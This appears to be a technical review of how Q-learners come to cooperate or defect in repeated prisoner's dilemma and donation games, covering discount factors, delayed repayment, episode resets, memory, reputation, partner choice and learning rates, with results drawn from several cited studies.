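Meylahn and Schäfer tested this formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates. For each combination they ran ten simulations of 200 million rounds, starting from optimistic, pessimistic and random tables and from each of the three equilibria. The donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, rescaled so that T = 1 and S = 0, lies within the range of payoffs they covered.

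They scored the predictions by macro F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. The boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and moving it in either direction lowered the score.

The formula was better at predicting whether mutual defection would fill more than half the rounds (a score of about 0.95) than whether mutual cooperation would (0.6 to 0.7). Near the boundary, the learners spent considerable time in states where one cooperated and the other defected. Exploration also interrupts cooperation directly. Two players who never abandoned win-stay lose-shift would both cooperate in about 82% of rounds at ε = 0.1 and 67% at ε = 0.2, so even modest switching to other strategies could bring the share below half.

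Grim trigger was almost absent from the simulations, although it has the lowest stability threshold in the repeated game. Its small gaps help explain this. In the donation game at γ = 0.85 and ε = 0.1, its smallest gap is only 0.23, compared with 1 for always defect and 1.68 for win-stay lose-shift. But at γ = 0.55 its smallest gap is slightly larger than that of win-stay lose-shift, so the gap can't be the whole explanation. The size of the fluctuations, which the boundary doesn't account for, probably matters too.

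### What a larger discount factor costs

Although these results favor a high γ, setting it very close to 1 makes the choice of action more sensitive to errors in the table, because the entries grow much faster than the differences between them. Against a win-stay lose-shift partner who doesn't explore, the value of cooperating after CC is 40 at γ = 0.9 and 400 at γ = 0.99, while its advantage over defecting rises only from 2.6 to 2.96. A 1% error in one entry is too small to change the choice at γ = 0.9 but large enough to reverse it at γ = 0.99.

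Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, the number of samples Q-learning needs to bring every entry within a fixed error grows as (1 − γ)^−4, apart from logarithmic factors. The best possible rate for any method is (1 − γ)^−3, which can be achieved by first estimating how the environment works and then planning with that estimate. Moving from the smallest γ that permits a delay of 10 to the smallest that permits a delay of 100 multiplies the number of samples by about 7,500 at Q-learning's rate and by about 800 at the best possible rate.

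In *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) first proved the fourth-power rate and constructed a problem with four states and two actions on which Q-learning does no better. The usual explanation is overestimation. Suppose two actions are both worth 10 and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 9 or 11. The larger estimate is 11 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 10.5. Q-learning uses this maximum in its targets, and bootstrapping carries the error into the entries for earlier states. With only one action, there is no maximum to take, and Q-learning achieves the best possible rate.

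Both rates describe the hardest problems, and some repeated games are easier. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2026) analyzes a version of Q-learning that reduces the noise in its updates. The number of samples it needs grows as H(1 − γ)^−2, where H is the difference in value between the best and worst states. Against win-stay lose-shift, H is b − c = 4 at any discount factor, because the learner can always restore cooperation after one bad round. Against grim trigger, a single defection ends cooperation permanently, so H is 4/(1 − γ) and the number of samples again grows as (1 − γ)^−3. Forgiving partners are therefore easier to learn about, and cooperation with them is more likely to recover from mistakes.

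With a constant learning rate, the variance of Q-value estimates also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), as Meylahn and Schäfer note. Lowering the learning rate, α, reduces this variance, but α must fall sharply as γ rises. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, the constant learning rate that guarantees a given accuracy shrinks roughly as (1 − γ)³, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about a thousand times smaller.

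This is partly why Meylahn and Schäfer tested no discount factor above 0.85. At that value, many of their pairs already switched between long spells of different strategies, and runs from different starting tables sometimes still differed after 200 million rounds in the share of time spent on each strategy. Their boundary also became less accurate as γ rose. In the donation game, cooperation can survive a delay of at most nine steps at γ = 0.85, so the formula's success is little evidence about cooperation whose payoff comes a hundred rounds later.

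### When players see or respond late

Repeated-game theorists are more optimistic about delay, because they can assume players are as patient as necessary. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2014) proved in *Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags* that cooperation can be an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma even when players observe each other's moves late. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) summarize the idea in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* as players waiting long enough before they respond to what they see.

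Delayed outcomes raise the discount factor that win-stay lose-shift needs to sustain cooperation. Suppose the players see the outcome of each round only in time for the round ten steps later. They can treat rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as another, and play win-stay lose-shift separately in all ten. Consecutive rounds of each game are ten steps apart, so each game's discount factor is γ^10. With rare exploration, γ^10 must exceed 0.25, so γ must exceed 0.871. For any fixed lag, some γ below 1 is large enough, as long as b is more than twice c.

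Q-learners could use the same arrangement if each kept a separate table for every game and updated it from that game's next round. Each table would then update like an ordinary Q-learner's with a lower discount factor, so the earlier thresholds apply. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, win-stay lose-shift would be stable with lags of up to ten rounds, but by Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary, cooperation would dominate only with lags of up to four. The basic delay condition, which leaves out exploration and the partner's learning, allows lags of up to fifteen rounds.

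People also cooperate less when responses are slow. Friedman and Oprea (2012) studied a prisoner's dilemma in which players could change their moves at any time. According to Nishimoto and colleagues, mutual cooperation increased as reaction delays shortened, because retaliation came sooner.

Nishimoto and colleagues ran a similar game with two 2025 language models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Two copies of a model played for 60 seconds and chose a move every second, but each move took effect after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds. The prompt mentioned the delay, gave the agents only the goal of maximizing their own reward, and assigned them a personality that was highly agreeable but neither conscientious nor emotionally stable.

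Mutual cooperation was most common without delay, fell sharply at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. When one agent's defection met no retaliation, it concluded that its partner was patient and defected again. The initial fall fits the delay condition, since a later penalty deters less. But the recovery conflicts with that condition, because discounting makes cooperation less attractive with every added second. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to slower cycles of retaliation. They reproduced the pattern with simple agents that usually played tit-for-tat and otherwise defected with a probability proportional to the delay.

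The recovery may depend on the length of the game. With a delay of 20 seconds, a defection takes 20 seconds to appear and the response to it another 20, so a 60-second game has no room for a longer cycle. The experiment also ran only ten trials at each delay. It shows that late responses can invite exploitation, but its agents did not learn by updating a Q-table, so it does not test the formulas for Q-learners.

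### Removing the discount factor

A learner can instead maximize its average reward per round over an unlimited future. A repayment of 5 then counts as 5 whether it comes after ten rounds or a thousand, and the delay condition becomes b > c. One gift and its repayment don't change an average over infinitely many rounds, so average-reward methods also estimate relative values, which measure how much total reward an action brings beyond the long-run average. Against win-stay lose-shift, defecting once after mutual cooperation gains 1 and then loses 4, so its relative value is 3 lower than cooperating's.

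The partner's learning remains an obstacle. Always defect is still stable, because a player who cooperates against it averages −1 instead of 0. With rare exploration and γ approaching 1, the earlier formulas imply that win-stay lose-shift is stable if b > 2c, but that cooperation dominates only if b > 3c, by Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary. If b is between 2c and 3c, cooperation should not dominate however close γ is to 1. One-step updates also still carry the repayment back through the table one state at a time.

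Dropping the discount factor doesn't make the amount of data needed independent of delay. The amount then depends on the game's mixing time, which is how long the starting state's influence takes to fade. A long delay usually means a long mixing time, because if the state records debts that fall due a hundred rounds later, the starting state can affect rewards for a hundred rounds. Wang and colleagues show that if this influence fades under every strategy, the number of samples needed to estimate Q-values up to a common constant grows with the cube of the mixing time and, to leading order, does not depend on γ. But learning a good strategy in the discounted problem generally still requires samples in proportion to (1 − γ)^−2.

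A grim-trigger partner who never explores defects forever once the learner defects. The learner averages 4 per round if it always cooperates and 0 if it defects even once.

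## Payoffs that fall in a later episode or leave no trace in the state

A high discount factor helps only if the repayment enters the sum that the Q-table estimates and the state records that the repayment is due. In the donation game, the correct entries for any state s satisfy

Q(s, C) − Q(s, D) = −c + γ [V(after C) − V(after D)],

where V(after C) and V(after D) are the average values of the states that the learner records next. Everything that cooperation brings later has to come in through the bracket. If the two values are equal, or if the update leaves them out, the bracket is zero and cooperating is worth c less than defecting at every γ.

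### The last round of an episode

In the last round of an episode, the update reduces to

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r − Q(s, a)],

and γ drops out. Take again the partner who repays cooperation in the last round of one twenty-round game at the start of the next. If that partner also cooperates in the last round, the learner's two entries approach 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. A learner that follows them gains 1 and then loses 5 in the first round of the next game. Monte Carlo learning makes the same mistake, since its sums stop at the same point.

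The boundary can also undermine cooperation within the episode if the state includes the round number. A patient learner facing grim trigger then learns to cooperate through round 19 and defect in round 20. Once both players do this, nothing that happens in round 19 affects round 20, so defection becomes the better choice in round 19 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

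If the state leaves out the round number, the learner averages the last round's targets with those of other rounds. Two players who always cooperate act after CC in nineteen of the twenty rounds, and one of those nineteen targets is a reward of 4 with no future value added. The learner therefore behaves as if its discount factor were 18/19 of γ, and its effective horizon cannot exceed 19 rounds however close γ is to 1. This horizon is long enough to support cooperation within the game, but the learner still never credits an action with a payoff in the next game.

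### Carrying value across the reset

A designer can let the last update bootstrap across the reset by adding γ times the value of the next episode's first state to the last reward. This alone does not help if every episode opens in the same blank state. The targets in the last round become 4 + γV(start) for cooperating and 5 + γV(start) for defecting. V(start) includes the partner's opening gifts, averaged over the games with and without one, but it adds the same amount to both targets, so defecting still leads by 1.

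The starting state therefore has to record what the learner did before the reset, which takes one bit in this example. If the partner's opening move affects nothing later in the game, the starting state that follows cooperation is worth 5 more than the one that follows defection. At γ = 0.99, cooperating is then worth −1 + 0.99 × 5 = 3.95 more than defecting. If the partner waited until the fifth round of the new game to repay, the states of all five rounds would have to include the bit.

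Discounting then applies across episodes as well. Within an episode of 50 steps, γ = 0.99 discounts only moderately, since a reward on the last step has a weight of 0.61 on the first. A repayment that comes ten such episodes later is 500 steps away, so its weight is 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. A gift of 5 is then worth 0.033, and cooperating is justified only if the gift is more than 152 times the cost. With b = 5 and c = 1, the delay condition requires γ above 0.9968. Treating many episodes as one long one, as some opponent-shaping methods do, therefore requires a γ much closer to 1 than a single episode does.

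One-step updates would also have to carry the value back through 500 entries. At α = 0.1, half of the value reaches the start of the chain after about 5,000 passes. Each pass takes ten episodes, so this would take about 50,000 episodes.

### When both actions lead to the same state

A game without resets has the same problem if the state does not record the cooperative act. Suppose the partner copies the learner's move from ten rounds earlier. A learner that always cooperates averages 4 per round and one that always defects averages 0, so a patient player should cooperate. But if the learner has no memory, cooperating and defecting both lead back to its only state, so the bracket is zero and the entries differ by −1.

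Geng and colleagues work out this case for pairs of memoryless learners in the donation game. The future term is the same for both actions, so it cancels, and the Q-value of cooperating is exactly c below that of defecting at every exploration rate. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes both Q-values about ten times larger but does not change the gap.

The state has to keep a record of the learner's move until the payoff arrives, so a memory of one round is no better against this partner. The learner's next state shows whether it has just cooperated, but one round later a newer move replaces that record, nine rounds before the partner responds. Unless the learner's successive actions are correlated, the states that follow cooperation and defection therefore have the same value.

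The obvious remedy is a longer memory, but the table grows quickly. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a memory of k rounds requires 4^k states and 2 × 4^k entries:

| Rounds remembered | Table entries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 2,048 |
| 10 | 2,097,152 |

At α = 0.1, an entry needs seven updates to move halfway to a fixed target. Moving every entry for a ten-round memory that far would take about 15 million rounds, even if the learner visited them all equally often. In practice it visits them very unequally. If both players prefer defection everywhere and explore with ε = 0.1, the probability that both cooperate throughout any given ten rounds is about 10^−26, so the learner would almost never update the entries for sustained mutual cooperation.

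Against a partner who copies the learner's move from ten rounds ago, the learner needs only its own last ten moves from that record, which take 2,048 table entries instead of two million. If only one delayed response can be pending at a time, a counter of the rounds remaining until it arrives is enough. Both simplifications require the designer to know in advance which events matter. With function approximation, the learner tries to learn a compact summary instead.

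### Cooperating with a past self

An ε-greedy learner often repeats the action it rates highest for long stretches. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that the resulting correlation between successive actions can keep a learner cooperating even at γ = 0.

The test checks whether short-sighted learners stay short-sighted. A news recommender, for example, might otherwise learn to change its users' interests so that their clicks become easier to predict. A learner passes if it defects rather than cooperates.

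The learner plays each step against its own previous action. Cooperating costs ½ now and brings 1 on the next step. This makes the game a donation game with b = 1 and c = ½, except that Krueger and colleagues subtract ½ from every reward:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the previous step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated on the previous step | ½ | 0 |

Always cooperating earns 0 per step, and always defecting earns −½. But on any single step, defecting earns ½ more than cooperating, and at γ = 0 only the current step counts. The learner does not observe its previous action, so its Q-table has two entries. Krueger and colleagues set each entry to the plain average of the rewards that action had earned, and used ε = 0.1.

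In three of the first five runs presented, the learner kept cooperating on 80 to 90% of steps. The same happened in 10 of all 30 runs, and the cooperation persisted when runs were extended from 3,000 steps to 50,000. But every run had a favorable start, with cooperation as the previous action and one invented memory of defecting after a defection and receiving −½. Without a start of this kind, the learner always learned to defect.

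The explanation is that the learner alternates between two habits. While cooperation has the higher entry, the learner cooperates on 95% of steps, so its previous action was almost always cooperation too. While defection has the higher entry, the learner's previous action was almost always defection. Apart from the steps where the habit changes, the average rewards are:

| Current habit | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
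|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperating | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Mostly defecting | −0.95 | −0.45 |

Defecting earns ½ more whether the learner is mostly cooperating or mostly defecting, but the table keeps only one average per action, taken over both habits. Nearly all of the learner's cooperation happens while it is mostly cooperating, when cooperating earns −0.05. More than half of its defection happens while it is mostly defecting, when defecting earns −0.45. If the learner spends 94% of its time in the cooperative habit, both averages come to about −0.05 and the table favors neither action. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the pooled data.

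In the cooperative runs, the two entries stayed close together, at around −0.07. In the other runs, they were about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting, close to the values in the bottom row of the table.

This balance lasts because the learner updates its preferred action nineteen times as often as the other. While it prefers to cooperate, it gets evidence in favor of defecting on only one step in twenty. When the entry for defecting becomes the higher one, the learner defects almost every time, earns ½ once and then −½ repeatedly, and that entry soon falls below the entry for cooperating.

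Geng and colleagues found a similar balance in pairs of memoryless learners that start with identical tables. It exists only if ε < 1 − √(c/b), and the pair reaches it only from sufficiently optimistic starting estimates. Cooperation then has the higher entry for a share of the time equal to

½ + [1/(2(1 − ε))] √{[b(1 − ε)² − c]/(b − c)}.

For b = 1, c = ½ and ε = 0.1, this share is 94%, so about 89% of actions are cooperative once exploration is included. That is near the top of the range Krueger and colleagues observed, although the formula applies to two learners with a small constant learning rate rather than one learner averaging its own past.

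This cooperation does not come from foresight, because the benefit of a cooperative act goes into the entry for the learner's next action, usually cooperation again, and never into the entry for the act itself. γ appears in neither of the formulas from Geng and colleagues, so a patient learner would cooperate no more than a short-sighted one. The effect also depends on the learner knowing little about what defection earns during cooperative spells. With these payoffs, the balance disappears once ε exceeds 0.29, because the learner then tries defection often enough in those spells to find out.

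### Selection among learners

A payoff that a learner's updates leave out can still influence training if an outer process selects among learners. Krueger and colleagues tested this with population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, after each interval, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. The learners used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probability of defecting directly instead of keeping a Q-table, again with γ = 0. They almost never learned to cooperate without selection, but often did when populations were large and intervals were short.

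Krueger and colleagues propose two reasons. One is that selection works over a longer period than a single update, so it can favor a learner for a benefit that an earlier action caused. When they replaced the copying with an outer learner that maximized total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only if T was greater than 1. The total can then include both the reward lost by cooperating and the benefit that follows.

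The other reason is that a learner's current policy is correlated with its previous action. A learner ranks higher if it cooperated on the previous step, and a learner whose current policy is cooperative probably did. This correlation would explain why population-based training produced some cooperation even with selection after every step.

In principle, selection over several episodes could favor cooperation whose reward comes in a later one. But selection compares whole learners by their total reward, so it needs many of them, and everything else that affects their rewards adds noise to the comparison.

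Krueger and colleagues also tested a way to prevent the cooperation, which they call context swapping. They run as many copies of the game as there are learners and move each learner to the next copy after every step. The benefit of a cooperative act then goes to a different learner, and a learner's action no longer indicates what happened one step earlier in the copy it is now playing. With swapping, no Q-learning run settled on cooperation. Under population-based training, cooperation fell nearly to its level without selection, although it still reached up to 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. Swapping worked less well in a simulated news recommender.

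These results suggest that designers who want cooperation have reason to be careful about changing partners. If a learner moves to a new partner before the old one repays it, and the new partner has no record of its actions, cooperating only lowers the learner's payoff by c.

### Reputation as a record

A reputation can carry a record of the learner's behaviour from one partner to the next. In Geng and colleagues' model, the state includes both the learner's reputation and its partner's, so cooperating and defecting lead to different rows of the Q-table. If the next partner sees the learner's reputation with probability q, cooperating with a player in good standing is better than defecting by γqb − c, which is 3.05 for b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.9.

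This works only if the learner's state includes its own reputation. If the state held only the partner's reputation, future partners would still punish defection, but the learner's next state would not depend on its action, so the advantage would again be −1, apart from correlations.

Geng and colleagues simulated 100 learners with these values of b, c and q at γ = 0.999. The learners began with tables that favored defection but came to cooperate with partners who appeared to be in good standing. However, a reputation that reflects only the latest action would not help with a partner who repays ten rounds later.

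In other models, reputation changes the reward instead of the state. In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, each playing a donation game with its four neighbors. The state is the number of cooperators among the learner and its neighbors. A learner's reputation rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects. The better its neighbors' reputations, the more the learner's reward depends on the average payoff in the neighborhood and the less on its own payoff.

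Zhao and colleagues varied the learning rate α and the discount factor γ between 0.02 and 0.98 and found cooperation only where α was small and γ large. At γ = 0.9, raising α turned a highly cooperative population into one that always defected. At α = 0.1, raising γ increased cooperation. Their explanation is that a high learning rate overwrites past experience, so learners settle on defection before reputations have built up, while a high γ gives weight to the delayed benefits of cooperating.

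The effect of γ makes sense because the state includes the number of cooperators, so a cooperative act raises that number and leads to a different row of the Q-table. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of foresight. With the payoffs in this test (a cost of 0.42 and a gift of 1.42), Zhao and colleagues' approximation implies that cooperating earns the higher immediate reward wherever the neighbors' average reputation exceeds 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cooperation there requires no foresight, so γ may matter mainly for whether the population ever reaches that level of reputation.

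In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same general pattern for α and γ with a state that holds only the learner's own last action. In their model, reputation adds to the reward and sets the exploration rate, so that learners with worse reputations than their neighbors explore more. Setting exploration this way increased cooperation even when reputation added nothing to the reward. When they combined it with larger reputation gains for disreputable cooperators and larger reputation losses for reputable defectors, cooperation stayed high for all values of α and γ between 0.1 and 0.9.

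The Q-table in this model does not record the reputation score. A learner that has cooperated for a long time earns more because its score is high, but its updates credit the extra reward to its latest cooperative action. Correlation between successive actions probably contributes to cooperation here, much as it does in the game against a past self.

### Recording the length of a partnership

Learners also don't need reputations if they can leave a partner and their state records how long the partnership has lasted. In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) had 20 learners play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. After each round, either player could end the partnership, and players without a partner then formed new pairs at random. Players knew nothing about a new partner's past.

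The state records the partner's last move and the number of rounds with that partner, up to M. This takes 4M − 1 states, including those in which the learner decides whether to stay. For M = 2, there are seven states and 14 Q-table entries.

Cooperation reached about 75% after five million episodes when learners could choose their partners, but they soon defected when matched at random. Most learners who had a choice defected against a new partner, stayed anyway, and cooperated from the second round on, either unconditionally or by tit-for-tat. They tended to leave established partners who defected. The early defection appeared within 100 episodes, but cooperation with established partners became common only after 100,000.

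In this arrangement, the consequence of defecting appears in the state. A learner that defects against an established partner risks returning to the new-partner state, which has a low value because new partners usually defect. With these payoffs, the penalty is only just large enough, since defecting against a cooperator and then spending one round in mutual defection earns 5 + 1, the same as two rounds of mutual cooperation. Russell and colleagues note that cooperation after one opening round of mutual defection is not an equilibrium for two players who automatically start again after any deviation. In a larger population, the danger of meeting a persistent defector may provide the extra deterrent needed.

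The learners update from the total reward over the rest of a 20-round episode, with γ = 1, so defection is again the better choice in the last round. But the state includes the number of rounds played with the partner, not the number left in the episode, so the learner cannot tell which round is last and averages it with earlier ones.

Raising M to 3 lowered cooperation to about 60% after ten million episodes, although the table grew only from 14 entries to 22. Most learners now defected for two rounds before cooperating. This deters defection more strongly, because a defection followed by two rounds of mutual defection earns 7, while three rounds of cooperation earn 9. But it also adds a round of mutual defection to every new partnership. Russell and colleagues attribute the decline to the greater variety of strategies and to frequent changes of partner, which made it harder for learners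 to distinguish strategies that brought lasting rewards from exploitable ones.

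## What happens when the partner is learning too

When the partner follows a fixed strategy, that strategy determines how long the payoff from cooperation is delayed. If the partner also uses Q-learning, the delay depends too on how often the partner tries cooperation and how much each trial changes its Q-table. Meanwhile, the learner's own estimates keep changing, usually in favor of defection.

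Suppose one player holds to tit-for-tat, and the other is a Q-learner with γ = 0.9 whose table correctly describes permanent mutual defection, with 0 for defecting and −1 for cooperating in every state. The Q-learner would now earn more by cooperating, but it has to discover that tit-for-tat returns a gift one round later. Applying the update rule by hand shows how long it takes before cooperating after mutual defection has the higher entry:

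| Q-learner's α | Q-learner's ε | Exploratory cooperations needed | Approximate rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 9 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 89 | 2,000 |

Even the shortest of these delays is far beyond the effective horizon, since at γ = 0.9 a reward 200 rounds away has a weight of less than one billionth. The tit-for-tat player in this example is also unusually patient. A second Q-learner whose table favors defection would not return the gift.

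When both partners are learning, each is part of the other's environment, so the environment changes as they learn. Because of this non-stationarity, Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof no longer applies.

### From mutual defection to cooperation and back

If two separate learners with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 both prefer defection in every state, each cooperates through random exploration in one round out of twenty on average. The correct Q-values are therefore 2.5 for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating.

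When a learner explores by cooperating after mutual defection, its partner usually defects. The learner receives −1, and its entry for cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.475. The partner receives 5, and its entry for defecting rises from 2.5 to 2.975. The learner's cooperation therefore reinforces the defection that the partner would have to give up in order to reciprocate.

In one round out of 400, both learners explore cooperation at once. Each receives 4, and both entries for cooperating rise from 1.5 to 1.975. Two more joint explorations in close succession would lift them to about 2.8, above the entry for defecting. But only one in twenty of a learner's exploratory cooperations coincides with the partner's, so the chance that three in a row do is one in 8,000, and the wait is roughly 160,000 rounds. The wait can be shorter because the entry for defecting fluctuates, falling by 1% in every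 round of mutual defection and jumping by almost 0.5 when the learner defects and the partner cooperates.

If only one learner comes to prefer cooperation, it cooperates alone, loses 1 each time and soon returns to defecting. If both switch at the same time, they cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, because their Q-values for that state have hardly changed. Their payoffs then alternate between 4 and 0, and the Q-value of cooperating after mutual defection climbs toward 21.

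Against a partner who alternates like this, a learner does better to defect after DD. It gets 5 instead of 4, and either way a round of mutual defection follows before the next opportunity. The learner's estimates don't reflect this at first, because the estimate for defecting includes the value of the state DC, which the learner has seldom visited since the change. With the old value of 2.5 for DC, the estimate for defecting is 5 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 7.25, far below the 21 for cooperating. Each exploratory visit to DC closes a tenth of the gap between its old value and its new one, and after a few dozen visits defecting after DD has the higher estimate again. One learner then stops cooperating, the other receives −1 for each further attempt, and the pair returns to mutual defection.

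A pair can leave this cycle if, before the alternation breaks down, the Q-value for cooperating after CC also becomes higher than the Q-value for defecting. Both players then follow win-stay lose-shift, which is a stable equilibrium at these settings.

### Optimistic starting tables

A suitable starting table can produce the same sequence without any lucky coincidences. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues prove that learners which begin by always defecting can reach win-stay lose-shift even if they never explore. They must start after a round of mutual defection, with estimates that satisfy

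P/(1 − γ) < Q(DD, C) < R/(1 − γ) − (R − P)/(1 − γ²) < Q(CC, C) < R/(1 − γ),

and Q(DD, D) must be lower than Q(CC, C). In the donation game at γ = 0.9, Q(DD, C) has to lie between 0 and 18.9, and Q(CC, C) between 18.9 and 40.

Suppose the entries after DD are 10 for cooperating and 20 for defecting, and those after CC are 25 and 30. With α = 0.1, the learners pass through three strategies:

| Rounds | Strategy | What changes in the table |
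|---|---|---|
| 1–69 | Always defect | Q(DD, D) falls from 20 to just below 10 |
| 70–77 | Cooperate only after DD | Q(CC, D) falls from 30 to 24.2 |
| From 78 | Win-stay lose-shift | Q(CC, C) rises from 25 toward 40 |

Both changes of strategy happen because the estimates for defecting are too high. Mutual defection has a payoff of 0, so the estimate for defecting falls until it is below the untested estimate for cooperating. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation then falls in the same way. A table initialized to zeros does not meet the conditions, because 0 is already the correct value of permanent mutual defection and the estimate for defecting does not fall.

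The proof assumes self-play, meaning that both players act from a single shared table. After CC or DD, they see the same state and choose the same action, so without exploration neither ever cooperates alone. Sharing a table also removes the delay in the partner's response, because any change to the table changes both players' strategies at once. With separate tables, one learner could change its strategy before the other, and it would then receive −1. Bertrand and colleagues call the self-play assumption the major limitation of their analysis.

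They extend the result to learners that explore. They assume that ε is small enough for win-stay lose-shift to remain an equilibrium, and that α is at most a constant times log(1/ε)/log(1/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. Under these conditions, with probability 1 − δ, the learners reach a cooperative strategy in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. That strategy may be win-stay lose-shift or the intermediate one, which cooperates in only half of the rounds.

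The simulations used γ = 0.6 and payoffs equivalent to a donation game in which the gift is worth nine times its cost, with 2 added to every payoff. Each combination of α and ε was tested in 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds, starting from an optimistic table. Cooperation was more likely when both parameters were small. No run produced cooperation when the learners took the worse-rated action with probability 0.2, which corresponds to ε = 0.4 in the convention used so far.

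Bertrand and colleagues attribute this failure to win-stay lose-shift no longer being stable. But with these payoffs, the stability condition for learners that explore requires only that γ exceed about 0.38, well below 0.6. Exploration probably caused the failure earlier, by lowering the inflated estimate for cooperating. Each exploratory cooperation that meets a defection reduces this estimate, and at this exploration rate it can fall to a realistic level before the learners switch.

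### The learning rate and lucky errors

A high learning rate mainly makes estimates noisier when the partner is fixed, but when the partner is also learning, it can destroy cooperation that both players' Q-values favour. Suppose two players follow win-stay lose-shift at γ = 0.9, with Q-values after CC of 40 for cooperating and 37.4 for defecting. One of them then defects by accident. The other receives −1 and moves to a state worth 36, so its target is −1 + 0.9 × 36 = 31.4. With α = 0.1, its Q-value for cooperating falls to 39.1, and it still prefers to cooperate after CC. With any α above 0.30, the value falls below 37.4, and a single accident makes the learner defect the next time both have cooperated.

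Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, mapped cooperation over the whole range of α and γ. Their game is equivalent to a donation game with a gift worth six times its cost. The learners had separate tables with entries near zero and remembered one round. Ding and colleagues discarded the first four million rounds of each run, set ε to 0.01 for the measurements and averaged 50 runs for each combination of α and γ.

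The map has three main regions. With a low α and a high γ, the learners mostly cooperated, and after a unilateral defection they usually defected together once and then resumed cooperation, as win-stay lose-shift prescribes. With a high α and a low γ, they always defected. When both parameters were low, some cooperation remained, and mutual cooperation (CC) and mutual defection (DD) were both common. Pairs that alternate between the two would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of cooperative and uncooperative spells.

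In sample runs at γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, cooperation almost disappeared when α was 0.9, so even a high discount factor did not make up for updates that replaced most of the old Q-value. Zhao and colleagues found effects in the same directions in their large population with reputations. Ding and colleagues also found that learners became more tolerant of a partner's defection before cooperation collapsed, and suggest that this tolerance could be an early warning.

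Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, compared versions of the learning process with and without sampling error and found that some noise can help cooperation. A low learning rate reduces this noise without removing it altogether. Their learners used Expected SARSA, which is closely related to Q-learning, but its target uses the average value of the learner's own next action, including exploration, instead of the highest value. One of their two games is the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, with every payoff divided by four.

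| Learning process | How often it led to win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|
| Each player switches at once to the exact best reply | At most 1.6% of starting strategy pairs |
| Small steps toward exact average values | At most 40–50% of random starting tables |
| Steps based on samples of actual play | 80–100% of runs at favorable settings |

In the middle row, the learners knew the partner's current strategy exactly and made no sampling errors. Pairs that entered the region leading to permanent defection stayed there. Sampling errors let pairs escape. In the sampled runs, the share of pairs in always defect or grim trigger rose and then fell, while the share in win-stay lose-shift kept growing.

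Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that noise dislodges pairs from win-stay lose-shift less easily than from the other two equilibria. Meylahn and Schäfer's comparison of gaps is consistent with this. In the donation game at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, an estimate must be wrong by 2.1 to change a win-stay lose-shift player's action, but only by 1 to change that of a player who always defects.

Geng and colleagues derive how often such escapes occur in a simpler case, the one-shot stag hunt, where each player's best reply is to match the other's action. Their learners share a table and update it from the average of a batch of B interactions. With R = 4, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, the rate of leaving cooperation falls with batch size roughly as exp(−4B/α), and the rate of leaving defection roughly as exp(−B/(16α)). Both become rarer as batches grow or the learning rate shrinks, but leaving defection is always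 far more common. In their simulations, pairs that started in defection began to cooperate sooner when batches were smaller.

In the repeated game, batch size had no consistent effect across all the settings Barfuss and Meylahn tested. In the runs they presented, learners reached high cooperation after about 100,000 steps with batches of a few thousand rounds, compared with about a million steps when they updated after every round. But the batch learners also had higher learning and exploration rates, which could account for some of the difference.

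Pairs cooperated most readily at intermediate exploration rates. At ε = 0.3 few pairs cooperated, and at ε = 0.03 cooperation took longer to appear. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that Sandholm and Crites saw little cooperation between learners in 1996 because their trials were too short and used too little exploration.

### Cooperation between learners with no memory

Learners with no memory can also cooperate for long periods, although neither can respond to what the other did. Their cooperation is a side effect of their two Q-tables changing together.

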